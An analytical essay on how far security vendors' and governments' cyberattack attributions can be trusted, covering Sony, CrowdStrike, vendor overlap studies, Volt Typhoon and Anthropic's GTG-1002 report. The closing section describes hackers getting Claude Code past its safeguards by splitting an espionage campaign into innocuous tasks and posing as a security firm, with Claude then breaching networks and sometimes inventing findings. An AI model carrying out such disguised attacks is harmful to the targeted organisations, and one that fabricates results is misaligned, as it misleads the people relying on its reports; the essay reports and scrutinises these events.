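On September 6, 2018, US prosecutors announced charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, over the Sony attack, the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and the WannaCry malware of 2017. Investigators had connected the attacks through shared code and linked email and social media accounts. Park has not been tried, but the published evidence was far more detailed than anything available in 2014.

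Norse therefore almost certainly had the wrong actor, and it probably had the wrong method too. Prosecutors described booby-trapped messages to Sony's staff, which would have given the hackers a way in without an insider. (North Korea could in principle have had inside help as well, but Norse was offering the insiders as an alternative to North Korea.)

Norse's method was also unlikely to reveal its mistake. A large company that lays people off will nearly always have a few skilled and resentful former employees, whoever attacks it, so finding some in the files was very weak evidence that they were responsible.

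### The Ukrainian howitzers, 2016

CrowdStrike made a much less successful claim six months after its DNC post. On December 22, 2016, it reported that Fancy Bear had hidden malware in an app that a Ukrainian officer had written to help aim the D-30, a Soviet-era howitzer. It said Ukraine had lost 80% of its D-30s in the war with Russian-backed separatists, the highest loss rate of any of its artillery pieces, and that the infected app "may have contributed" to those losses.

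The loss figure supposedly came from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a British think tank that publishes yearly estimates of the world's armed forces. CrowdStrike had taken it from a blogger in Russian-occupied Crimea who cited the institute. VOA's *Cyber Firm Rewrites Part of Disputed Russian Hacking Report* (2017) reports that when the US-funded broadcaster asked the IISS about the figure, the institute disavowed the CrowdStrike report and said the company had never contacted it. On March 23, 2017, after talking to an IISS researcher, CrowdStrike replaced the 80% with 15 to 20%. It also deleted the comparison with other artillery and the sentence about the app's contribution to the losses.

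CrowdStrike's claim about the effect of the hacking therefore did not hold up, while its claims about who did it and how remain unsettled. CrowdStrike insisted that the revision did not affect its "core premise" that Fancy Bear had planted the malware. The IISS declined to comment on the hacking. Ukraine's defence ministry denied both the losses and the hacking, but an army at war has an obvious reason to deny that the enemy has got into its targeting software.

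Even if the 80% loss figure had been correct, it would have been weak evidence that the malware contributed to the losses. Howitzers used heavily at the front may suffer high losses for reasons unrelated to the app. CrowdStrike could examine the malicious program, but it had no records connecting infected phones with destroyed howitzers.

Dmitri Alperovitch, CrowdStrike's co-founder, had presented the report as further evidence of Russian interference in the US election, because the company had found Fancy Bear's malware in both places. His argument depended on nobody else using the malware, not on the number of howitzers lost. The DNC attribution now has much better support than that argument.

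The claim probably failed on the loss figure because the figure's owner was outside CrowdStrike and could object to how it was used. Far fewer people could check whether the malware had come from Fancy Bear, so that part of the claim could have been just as wrong without anyone forcing a correction.

### How little two vendors see in common

Researchers don't have the truth to compare attributions against, so they have compared vendors with each other. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) studied the paid services of two leading vendors, which they had to keep anonymous. Customers may not share this material, so one of the researchers took an internship at an organisation that subscribed to both. The data covered 2013 to 2018 and consisted of 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators of compromise.

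The team used a public list of aliases to find 22 groups that both vendors claimed to track. For each group, it checked what share of the indicators appeared in both vendors' material. The average overlap was 2.8% for internet addresses, 4.0% for domain names and 2.5% for file fingerprints. The highest overlap for any group was 21.0%, for internet addresses. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it on average more than a month after the other, although this comparison used only a few dozen cases.

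These numbers measure overlap in coverage and shouldn't be read as an error rate of 96% or more. Two vendors with different customers can both be right about a group while seeing different servers and files. One vendor may also have mixed two groups together, or the list of aliases may have matched different groups. The overlap figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. They do suggest that a second vendor often has no evidence of its own about the traces in a first vendor's report, so its silence is weak evidence about whether the report is right.

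In *Reading the Tea leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) measured the accuracy and coverage of a wide range of public and commercial threat feeds, which are lists of suspicious addresses and files. They found "significant limitations" in using the feeds for their stated purpose. But accuracy in this line of research means that an entry belongs on the list, so an address can be correctly listed as malicious even when nobody knows who is using it. According to Bouwman and colleagues, this study and others like it found that no two feeds shared more than 10% of their entries.

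Customers don't seem to be measuring accuracy either. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence, and several of them called it more "accurate" than the free kind. When the researchers pressed them, they turned out to mean that the lists were shorter and wasted less of their analysts' time. They did not bring up the attacks that a short list might miss. (Eleven of the 14 worked in the Netherlands and three in Japan, so other markets may differ.)

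### Accuracy that means agreement with a report

*A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) is probably the largest survey of published attributions. The researchers used a language model to extract who had attacked whom from 1,509 reports from 2014 to 2023. The model found a named actor in 1,089 of them (72.2%). In a sample of about 120 reports, it found 80% of the actors it should have, and 98% of the actors it extracted were correct extractions.

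"Correct" here means that the report contained the name, so a model that accurately copies a vendor's mistake is still scored as correct. The researchers also rated 93.6% of the reports as highly credible, but they based this on who had published them and did not compare the contents with later evidence. Their finding that China attacked the United States 31 times as often as the United States attacked China is a ratio of published accusations. The real ratio could be quite different, given who does most of the publishing.

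One of the survey's examples shows how a superseded attribution can survive. The survey attributes its shortest attack, which took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off air in April 2015, to the Cyber Caliphate, a group "reportedly linked" to Islamic State. Within about two months, the vendor FireEye had publicly connected the attack to APT28 instead, and in April 2025 the French government blamed the GRU. The jihadist label had been a false flag. FireEye's attribution looks right, but the survey gives only the discredited one.

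*APT-ClaritySet* (Yin, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has the most impressive accuracy figure. It is a collection of 34,363 malicious files sorted by the group that supposedly used them. Experts checked 1,906 of the labels and judged 1,838 (96.43%) correct, 40 suspicious and 11 wrong. They could not determine the other 17.

According to the appendix, the experts looked for the original intelligence source for each file, then checked that the source attributed the file to the group on the label and that the file's fingerprint matched. The 96.43% therefore measures agreement with published sources. If a vendor had attributed a Russian program to North Korea and the label repeated this, the experts would have marked the label correct.

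The collection had also lost many of its hardest cases before the check. When sources disagreed about a file, Yin and colleagues kept the majority's answer only if the majority was large enough, and otherwise changed the label to "unknown". They required a Gini coefficient, G = 1 − Σp², of 0.2 or less, where p is the share of sources behind each name. With two competing names, at least about 89% of sources had to agree. This rule is sensible for building a dataset, but it removes the disputes most useful for measuring vendors' reliability.

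Yin and colleagues found signs of those disputes in an older collection, APTracker. Of the 63,152 files they could obtain, only 60 were duplicates labeled with the names of different groups. These labels aren't necessarily wrong, because two groups can use the same program.

Researchers who build automatic attribution tools face the same difficulty. *AURA* (2025) describes one that uses several AI agents. For a Trend Micro report on Pawn Storm, another name for APT28, the tool's first guess was APT29 and its second was APT28. The evaluation lists APT28 as the "True Actor", so it credits the tool for matching the vendor's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion was right.

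For most groups, public records list no unique behaviour that outsiders could compare with an attack to check a vendor's attribution. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) combined two public knowledge bases covering 807 groups and looked for techniques, programs or exploited software flaws recorded for only one group. It found none for 64% of the groups, even after adding details from the underlying reports.

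This is partly because the knowledge bases contain very little about obscure groups. The vendors may still be right, since they hold evidence they don't publish, but outsiders have little to test most of their attributions against.

### Databases that record disagreement

*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) states that providers "often assign conflicting actors" to the same activity, but gives no figure. The best place to look for one is probably the *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC). It covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024 and lists attributions in a separate file, so one incident can have several.

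The EuRepoC (2023) codebook has a code for "Contested attribution" and fields for the date of each attribution, who made it, and whether a vendor or a government spoke first. This is more than the other collections offer, but the codebook doesn't define "contested", so a foreign ministry's routine denial might count the same as a rival investigation. It also has no code for an attribution that its maker later withdrew or that later evidence refuted. Norse's theory about the Sony attack could therefore be recorded as part of a dispute without any indication that it was the theory rejected.

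EuRepoC selects "settled attributions" to give each incident on its public dashboard a clear attacker and victim, so "settled" doesn't mean proven.

A rough measure of agreement should still be possible. Heidelberg University's *Codebook Heidelberg Cyber Conflict Dataset (HD-CY.CON) 1.0* (2021), from the repository's predecessor, has a separate field for the country that security companies blamed. Someone could take the incidents in which a company made an attribution before a government did, and count how often they named the same country. The result would probably make the companies look more accurate than they are, because governments can read their reports before making their own attributions. The test would also be fairly easy to pass, because a company that confused two Russian groups, such as APT28 and APT29, would still have named the right country.

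## What do vendors gain from publishing, and what do they leave out?

Vendors publish only part of what they find. They sell fuller findings to subscribers and keep some for their own use. Check Point Research acknowledged in *2025* (2026) that it does not publish a large portion of what it uncovers, although it uses those findings to protect customers. Both money and politics affect which cases a vendor makes public.

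### Reports as advertising

A company that buys security software can't easily tell whether the software works. If nothing bad happens, the software may have stopped an attack, or there may not have been one. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) argues that vendors address this problem by publishing technical accounts of dramatic break-ins. Buyers can then presume that staff who are able to analyse a foreign army's malware can also protect a bank. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at Kaspersky, wrote in 2015 that the purpose of a public report was "a PR-coup" that would bring in subscribers and impress the industry.

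A report is a better advertisement for the vendor when the attacker is formidable. One threat researcher told Maschmeyer and colleagues that a case needs "something unique" to get into a public report, such as a zero-day, an attack on a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This gives vendors a reason to call an attacker advanced when the evidence is unclear. Victims have a similar reason, because it is less embarrassing to be breached by a government than by an amateur with a stolen password.

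Vendors also gain from publishing quickly. *Statecraft and Strategy Under the Eroding Monopoly of Cyber Intelligence*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, explains that the first company to publish a detailed analysis gets the attention. If a vendor spends another month ruling out alternatives, a rival may publish first.

If a company's accusation is wrong, someone else may suffer the consequences. Romanosky (2017), in *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Attacks*, points out that before a government accuses another state, it has to consider whether doing so could escalate the conflict or damage negotiations. A company faces fewer of these constraints, and it gains prestige and extra demand for its services.

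What a vendor can see also depends largely on who its customers are, as with Mandiant's mostly American list of APT1 victims. Customers' contracts may also restrict what the vendor can publish about them.

### What holds vendors back

Vendors also have good reasons to be careful. Once a company publishes file fingerprints and server addresses, its rivals can look for mistakes, as Cisco Talos did with the supposed Chinese code match in Olympic Destroyer. A company that sells its judgment has a lot to lose from a public error, and CrowdStrike's retraction of its howitzer figure was presumably embarrassing.

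According to CFR, companies often show their findings to competitors before publishing, and form informal working groups when they don't yet understand an attack. This probably prevents some errors, but it also means that two companies publishing matching accounts in the same week may have shared their findings beforehand.

These checks work much better for claims about what a piece of malware does than for claims about who sent it. Rivals may have little other evidence for checking an attribution, since Bouwman and colleagues found little overlap between two leading vendors' indicators. And a wrong attribution damages a company's reputation only if the truth comes out.

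### The victims who can't pay

Charities, activist groups and independent journalists rarely buy expensive security services. Maschmeyer and colleagues wanted to know whether vendors neglect attacks on these groups, which they call civil society. They collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018. Vendors wrote 629 of them, and the other 71 came from independent research centres such as Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates the hacking of activists and dissidents.

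The researchers coded each report for whether and how prominently it discussed a threat to civil society, where the victims were, and which state the writers blamed. They also looked for commercial spyware, the hacking software that companies sell to governments.

Only 82 of the vendors' reports (13%) discussed threats to civil society. Such threats were the main subject of 22 reports, a secondary subject of 30, and got a passing mention in 30. Eight reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against specific targets, and two of those mentioned civil society. Meanwhile, Citizen Lab found the servers behind such spyware in 12 countries in 2012 and in 51 by 2018.

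Vendors and independent researchers also blamed different countries for attacks on civil society. Vendors attributed 35 of 40 operations to China, Russia or Iran. Independent researchers attributed 6 of 17 to those three, and the rest to governments that included Mexico, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Vendors reported no civil society victims in South America and only three operations against civil society in Africa, all in Egypt. Independent researchers published about a ninth as many reports but found twelve cases in five African countries.

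The 13% is hard to interpret because nobody knows what share of all attacks is aimed at civil society. If the true share were 10%, vendors would be over-reporting these attacks. Maschmeyer and colleagues had decided that a small share in vendor reports would confirm their hypothesis and a majority would refute it. That test is lenient, since hardly anyone would expect most hacking to be aimed at charities and activists. The independent reports don't supply the true share either, because Citizen Lab looks for attacks on activists, and the researchers concede that this sample is also biased.

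Their three case studies are more informative because each has some outside evidence of whom the hackers targeted. In the first, which Citizen Lab called Tainted Leaks, hackers stole a journalist's emails and released them with false material mixed in. Citizen Lab found circumstantial evidence pointing to the Russian group APT28. Civil society made up 21% of the targets in the wider campaign, just behind governments at 24%. In another APT28 campaign, the vendor SecureWorks had found that civil society made up 36% of the targets. Yet of 57 vendor reports on APT28, only 15 mentioned civil society and only two gave it priority. (The article gives the number that left it out as 39, but 57 minus 15 is 42, which also fits its figure of 74%.) A share of targets and a share of reports aren't quite comparable, but anyone who relied on the vendors' reports would think that APT28 only occasionally targeted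 civil society.

The second case was a crude campaign against Tibetan activists, which Citizen Lab estimated cost the hackers about $1,000. No vendor had reported it. Recorded Future published a report on the same hackers six months after Citizen Lab did, by which time the hackers' methods had become more sophisticated.

The third involved Tropic Trooper, a group with suspected links to China that had attacked Tibetan activists as well as governments and companies. Five vendor reports covered the group and none mentioned civil society. One was by the consultancy PwC, whose analysts cited Citizen Lab's earlier work on the group and so presumably knew about the Tibetan victims. In another, Trend Micro listed a web domain with "tibetnews" in its name among the indicators of compromise, but didn't discuss it. This is the study's best evidence that vendors leave out things they know. (It isn't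 conclusive, because an analyst can copy a domain into a long list without thinking about what it means.)

The study can't establish why vendors neglect civil society. They may choose cases that will impress rich customers, as Maschmeyer and colleagues believe, or they may not see most attacks on people who don't run their software. Both explanations would produce similar counts. To distinguish between them, the researchers had only one formal interview with a threat researcher, and they acknowledge that their data don't allow a causal analysis. They also counted only public reports. Vendors may have told subscribers more about attacks on activists, but that would have done little to help the activists.

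Deibert also directs Citizen Lab, which supplied all three cases, and the article ends with a call for foundations to fund more independent research. The researchers therefore have a stake in their conclusion, much as vendors do. That is a reason to look closely at which cases they chose, but not to reject the counts, particularly since they have shared their dataset.

The study's conclusions hold even if every vendor report is accurate. Suppose there are 100 attacks, 50 on companies and 50 on activists, and vendors publish accurate reports on 20 of the attacks on companies and 2 of those on activists. A reader who relies only on these reports will conclude that about 91% of attacks are aimed at companies, when the correct figure is 50%. Checking the 22 reports more carefully won't reveal the mistake. The reader would need to know about the other 78 attacks, or at least how vendors chose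 which ones to publish.

### Whose hackers get named

Exposing American hackers, who are among the best in the world, would show off a vendor's skill. Western companies do this less than they used to, which suggests that other considerations also affect what they publish. In *The rise of responsible behavior*, Yoffe, Matania and Sommer (2025) used statistics and selected cases to study Western companies' reports on Western hacking groups between 2010 and 2022. They found that both the number and depth of these reports declined notably. They call the early years an "Age of Innocence", when business motives drove publication, and argue that geopolitics increasingly influenced later decisions.

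They use "responsible behavior" to mean that companies balance their own interests against national security. Yoffe's *Politics and Company norms in the Global Cyber Arena* adds human rights as a third consideration. Whether this is responsible depends on whose security is at stake, and a Chinese or Iranian victim of a Western operation would probably say it isn't.

A decline in reports need not mean that companies are holding back, since Western hackers may also have become harder to catch. Dominik Reichel, a malware analyst who has published research for the American vendor Palo Alto Networks, took up a related puzzle in *Where Have All the Complex Windows Malware and Their Analyses Gone?* (2026). According to a summary by the Russian vendor Positive Technologies, *What happened to public analyses of complex malware?*, he thinks that some Western tools go unanalysed in public partly because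 an analysis might expose intelligence or police work. (A Russian company has its own reasons for passing this on.)

Romanosky and Boudreaux (2021), in *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Incidents*, say that American threat intelligence companies avoid openly attributing operations to the US government. They cite a Council on Foreign Relations database that listed only 22 operations with at least partial US sponsorship, and note that the small number has several possible explanations. One is probably that American vendors mainly protect customers whom American spies have little reason to hack. But if a vendor does recognise an American operation, it also has to consider its relationship with the US government, an important client and regulator, before publishing.

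Vendors face less risk at home when they name other countries. Ash Carter, then US secretary of defence, said in 2015 that when companies "out" a group of attackers, "we take notice and share that information". Defense One's *Private Companies Shouldn’t Be The Ones Crying ‘State-Sponsored Hack!’* (2016) quotes him and explains that private accusations appeal to Washington because they put pressure on a foreign government without the diplomatic consequences of an official accusation.

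### The country missing from Palo Alto's report

A company may also avoid naming a foreign government to protect its business. In February 2026 Palo Alto Networks exposed a group that had broken into government and infrastructure organisations in 37 countries, and attributed the attacks to a "state-aligned group that operates out of Asia". Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that a draft had linked the hackers to Beijing, and that executives had the wording changed because they feared retaliation against staff in China or clients elsewhere. Claims Journal (2026), which carried the story, adds that China had just banned the software of about 15 American and Israeli security companies, including Palo Alto.

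Palo Alto answered that "attribution is irrelevant". Its spokeswoman later said that the wording had nothing to do with Chinese procurement rules, and called any other suggestion "speculative and false". The account of the draft comes from two anonymous people, and Reuters did not have the draft's exact wording. The account is still plausible, because Palo Alto had blamed China for other hacks as recently as September 2025 and left strong hints in the published version. For example, the hackers' activity fitted a time zone that includes China, and they turned to Czech government systems after the Czech president met the Dalai Lama. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the rival vendor SentinelOne, had seen similar activity and attributed it to China.

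If the executives hoped for better treatment, they don't seem to have received it. China's internet regulator opened a security review of Palo Alto's products on August 6, 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's cybersecurity regulator conducts review of Palo Alto Networks products* (2026). The state news agency's brief notice gives protecting critical infrastructure as the reason and doesn't mention the hacking report.

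The Australian commentary *If we can’t name China’s cyberattacks, we lose trust in ourselves*, published in The Strategist, responded to the episode by calling on industry to find "its national interest, not just its financial one". Western companies that did so might name China more often, but they would presumably be even less willing to name Western governments.

### Kaspersky on American hackers

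Kaspersky has the opposite national interest from an American vendor, and at least one of its major findings about American hacking has held up well. In February 2015 the company described hackers it called the Equation Group, whose tools could survive a hard drive being wiped by rewriting the drive's built-in software. Kaspersky didn't name a government, but it reported that the group had exploited two then-unknown software flaws before they appeared in Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges and that researchers generally attribute to the United States and Israel.

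Support came from a leak in August 2016, when someone using the name Shadow Brokers published a set of hacking tools. Kaspersky found that the tools shared an unusual piece of encryption code with the Equation Group's malware. The Intercept, a news site with access to Edward Snowden's documents, then found that a string of characters in a secret US National Security Agency (NSA) manual also appeared in the tools. The manual was independent of Kaspersky, so this match is real corroboration.

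In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products, and Congress banned them from government use by law that December. The department cited ties between Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence agencies, Russian laws that could force the company to help those agencies, and antivirus software's deep access to computers. These are serious reasons for a government to keep the software off its machines, but they have no bearing on whether the Equation Group finding was correct.

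Kaspersky may still be selective. It has published research on Russian-speaking groups, including Sofacy, but it generally doesn't name the government behind an attack, whichever country is involved. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, says Russia's private security companies play a key role in the country's cyber activity, so it is reasonable to wonder what any of them has decided not to publish about Russia.

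Kaspersky's work also shows why Western companies might withhold findings. In March 2018 Kaspersky exposed a spying campaign it called Slingshot. CyberScoop then reported, citing current and former US officials, that Slingshot was an American military operation against Islamic State and al-Qaeda. An American vendor that found the same malware could have had a defensible reason to keep quiet, and its readers would not have known that anything was left out.

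### Volt Typhoon and China's reply

Chinese organisations also publish attributions. The best-known dispute began on May 24, 2023, when Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, accused Chinese state hackers of breaking into American critical infrastructure. Microsoft called the group Volt Typhoon. The group mainly used tools already on its victims' computers, a method known as living off the land, so it left little malware to analyse. In February 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA warned that the hackers were preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis.

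China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) answered with three reports in 2024. The first, *Volt Typhoon*, makes the fair complaint that Microsoft and the Five Eyes agencies had published indicators of compromise without explaining how they knew the hackers worked for China. CVERC also pointed out that Microsoft's naming scheme had labels for state hackers from eight countries, none of them a Five Eyes member, which fits what Romanosky and Boudreaux found about American companies.

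CVERC then offered an alternative culprit, a ransomware gang called Dark Power. Its argument went as follows:

1. The two 2023 publications listed 29 different malicious files.
2. VirusTotal, a Google service that scans suspicious files, had records of 13 of them.
3. Those records linked the files to five internet addresses.
4. All five addresses appeared in a report on Dark Power by the American vendor ThreatMon, in a list hidden behind the picture on its back cover.
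5. Volt Typhoon was therefore "more likely a cybercrime group".

The argument fails at the third step. VirusTotal runs files on test computers and records which addresses those computers contact, including ones that have nothing to do with the malware. Two of the five addresses are in blocks registered to Microsoft, and the other three belong to Akamai and Edgecast, which deliver web content for thousands of clients. Ordinary Windows machines contact such addresses all the time. CVERC's own table linked two of the addresses to all 13 files, which should have been a warning. Such addresses are even weaker clues than the free tools that Mandiant considered too common to identify anyone.

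The hidden list was odd, and CVERC deserves some credit for finding it. In its second report, CVERC cited an anonymous ThreatMon insider who supposedly said that intelligence agencies had made the company remove the addresses. ThreatMon's technology chief, Gökhan Yüceler, called this "entirely false and baseless". According to The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*, he said the company had removed them because later analysis suggested they might be wrong. His explanation fits the addresses, so it doesn't rest only on his word.

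CVERC had also drawn on research by another American vendor, Trellix. In The Record's article *Beijing accused of misusing Western research*, Trellix's head of threat intelligence, John Fokker, said this research did not support a connection between Dark Power and Volt Typhoon. The article also describes a misreading of Mandiant, which had written that it had not directly observed Volt Typhoon break into a certain brand of network device. CVERC presented this as contradicting CISA, which had warned that the group was attacking such devices. But Mandiant was only describing what it had seen, and CISA may have seen more.

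These replies come from interested parties. The companies are American, and The Record belongs to Recorded Future, another vendor. The companies still know best what their own research supports. They can show that CVERC misused their work, but that doesn't prove that Volt Typhoon is Chinese.

Much of CVERC's remaining argument was about money. American agency heads testified about Volt Typhoon on January 31, 2024, days before the president's budget request was due. Microsoft received its first orders under a $9 billion Pentagon cloud programme two months before it named the group. Lumen Technologies, a telecoms company that linked Volt Typhoon to a network of hijacked routers, won a $110 million defence contract a month before publishing. These dates are weak evidence, because large American technology companies win government contracts all the time. More importantly, agencies would ask for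 money to counter a real threat just as eagerly as an invented one.

The third report, CVERC's *Volt Typhoon III* (2024), called Volt Typhoon a false-flag operation by American intelligence, which fits poorly with the earlier claim that a ransomware gang was responsible. Its main evidence was Marble, a leaked American toolkit that disguises the text inside malicious programs and can add words in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Persian or Arabic. Marble is a good reason to distrust foreign words found in malware. But CVERC didn't show that anyone had used it in the Volt Typhoon attacks, and hackers who mostly use their victims' own software have relatively little code of their own in which to plant such words.

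Chinese officials may also have admitted to the Volt Typhoon intrusions, but this is disputed. Schneier, in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, quotes a Wall Street Journal story about a secret December 2024 meeting at which Chinese officials linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", though most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission. SecurityWeek's headline, *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*, left out the ambiguity. The account comes from unnamed people, and only the Americans' interpretation of the remarks is known.

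China's responsibility seems much more likely than CVERC's alternative explanations. Microsoft, Secureworks, Bitdefender and other companies have reported attacks by the group, and five governments have blamed China. But these accusers are all on one side of the dispute, and outsiders can't tell how much they rely on the same evidence.

The exchange continued in August 2026, when US authorities seized internet domains that they said Chinese state hackers had used against critical infrastructure. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that the statement lacked evidence and accused the NSA of attacking China's national time service, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), published in the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times. Both governments could be right about the other's hacking, but someone who reads only one country's reports will learn a lot about its rival's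 operations and very little about its own.

### What a motive predicts

Both sides in the Volt Typhoon dispute argued from motive. In *China's Influence Ops*, SentinelOne interpreted CVERC's third report as an attempt to weaken support for American surveillance and to get Microsoft's products out of Chinese government offices. CVERC may well have had those aims, but it could also have had good evidence. The problem with its first report was the five addresses, which would be useless as evidence even if a neutral party had collected them.

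A motive counts against a claim only to the extent that it makes a false claim more likely. CrowdStrike had much the same commercial reasons to publish its sound attribution of the Democratic National Committee break-in and its mistaken howitzer figure, but it had stronger evidence for the attribution.

A vendor's motives are a guide to what it leaves out. From its customers and home country, one could have predicted fairly well that its reports would seldom cover attacks on activists and would hardly ever cover its own government's operations. American vendors' silence about American operations is therefore very weak evidence that there are none. Likewise, if an AI developer accuses a Chinese competitor of copying its models, or an evaluator depends on developers for its income, their interests are a reason to ask which other cases they found and didn't publish.

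A vendor's motives affect how far to trust claims that nobody can check, such as those about an attacker's skill or the size of a campaign, because exaggerating them helps sales and carries little risk. Motives can also make a claim more credible. When Palo Alto blamed China for a hack in September 2025, it had staff in Beijing and Shanghai who might suffer as a result, so it had good reason to be sure before publishing.

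## Have AI companies' claims about attacks and model copying held up?

Since November 2025, the AI developer Anthropic has accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its model, Claude, to run a spying campaign, and seven Chinese AI companies of copying Claude. Neither accusation has been refuted, but few outsiders can check them because most of the evidence is in Anthropic's own records. Its claims about what people did with Claude are probably reliable, but it is much harder to assess who those people worked for, and Anthropic has published little that would help.

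### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on November 13, describes the spying campaign. In mid-September, Anthropic noticed a group, which it named GTG-1002, misusing Claude Code, which lets Claude write and run programs by itself. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, and believed this was the first documented cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention at scale.

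The hackers had built a framework, a program that split an attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to Claude one at a time. A person only had to enter a target to start it. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. A person had to approve starting the break-in, using stolen passwords and the final choice of which data to take. In a web summary with the same title, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign.

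Anthropic admitted that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. It also acknowledged that the hackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools and that it could see only their use of Claude.

The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the web summary, which had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second, to say "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The original rate was probably hundreds of times too high. Anthropic had used the speed as evidence that no human could have been doing the work, and that argument still holds, since nobody types several requests a second. But an ordinary script can send requests that fast, so the rate shows that the process was automated and provides little evidence of how much Claude decided.

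### What the critics found missing

Anthropic described the campaign phase by phase, with a diagram and two worked examples. It did not name the victims or the tools, and it published no server addresses, file fingerprints or samples of the hackers' instructions. It also gave no reason for blaming China.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise and that its techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections", according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that defenders still didn't know which tasks AI had actually sped up, how often people had to step in or how reliable Claude's output was.

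The Stack, a technology news site, collected harsher reactions. A hacker who goes by djnn wrote that the report "smells like bullshit", because a threat report is supposed to help other people find the same attackers on their own networks. The site contrasted the report with one that the vendor Volexity published in October 2025 about a different group with suspected links to China. Volexity released indicators, but it couldn't see the hackers' conversations with an AI model, so it inferred that they had used AI from the pace and variety of the campaigns and from "nonsensical decisions" in them.

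When a US senator was alarmed by Anthropic's report, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect Anthropic from competitors. Anthropic does want regulation, but LeCun had an interest too, because Meta was releasing open models that such regulation might restrict. Neither company's interest has much bearing on whether somebody used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations.

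Another objection is that Chinese spies had little reason to use an American model whose owner could watch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that in their place she would have built something in-house. She suggested that the hackers wanted Washington to notice them. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the job than the alternatives and the hackers didn't expect to get caught. Still, their use of Claude is slight evidence that they were a contractor or a less disciplined group rather than a careful intelligence agency.

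### Anthropic's reasons for naming China

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had given indicators of compromise to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had sharing agreements, but didn't want to release them publicly. He also gave some reasons for the attribution. The hackers' servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and their targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. They mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he couldn't discuss.

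Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities, repeated much of this under oath at a congressional hearing on December 17, 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He added that the hackers took lunch breaks on Chinese time, and that the best technical evidence came from the network they used to hide their location.

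The working hours are good evidence of where the hackers lived, unless the hackers faked them. China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia, among others, so the holiday matters, but Anthropic hasn't said which one it was. The hours tell us little about who sponsored the hackers, because an employee of a private hacking company keeps much the same hours as an intelligence officer. The targets don't help much either, because many governments would like to read the files of technology companies and foreign ministries. This was one of Carr's objections to Mandiant's report on APT1.

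That leaves the hidden network, which Graham described as private and under the hackers' control. A match with an earlier Chinese operation would therefore be fairly strong evidence, much stronger than a match on a service that anyone can rent. But it would still depend on the earlier operation having been attributed correctly, and outsiders can't examine the match.

Anthropic has also stated the attribution with varying confidence. The full report calls GTG-1002 a Chinese state-sponsored group without qualification, while the web summary makes the attribution with "high confidence". A new threat report in September 2026 called it a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". Anthropic didn't explain the change, which may reflect loose drafting or lower confidence.

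### How far each part of the claim holds

Somebody very likely used Claude in a large hacking campaign. Anthropic had the conversations, and the story is embarrassing for the company because its safeguards failed and, according to Graham, it took up to two weeks from the first confirmed attack to notice. A company might exaggerate such an episode, but inventing it and then repeating it under oath would be reckless.

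The number of successful break-ins is less certain. Claude sometimes reported successes that hadn't happened, so its output can't show which break-ins were real. Anthropic wrote that its investigation "validated" a handful, and it notified affected organisations, so some of them may have confirmed the damage. Anthropic hasn't explained how it validated the break-ins.

Claude probably did most of the hands-on work too, but the figure of 80% to 90% is hard to interpret because Anthropic isn't consistent about what it is a percentage of. In the report it is a share of "tactical operations", and in the web summary a share of the campaign. In Graham's testimony it is a share of the campaign's tasks in one place and of work that people used to do in another. It doesn't seem to be a share of time. In one worked example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human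 spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours stealing a database, and the human spent 5 to 20 minutes. If the shorter times go together and the longer times go together, the human did about 3% to 5% of the work by time.

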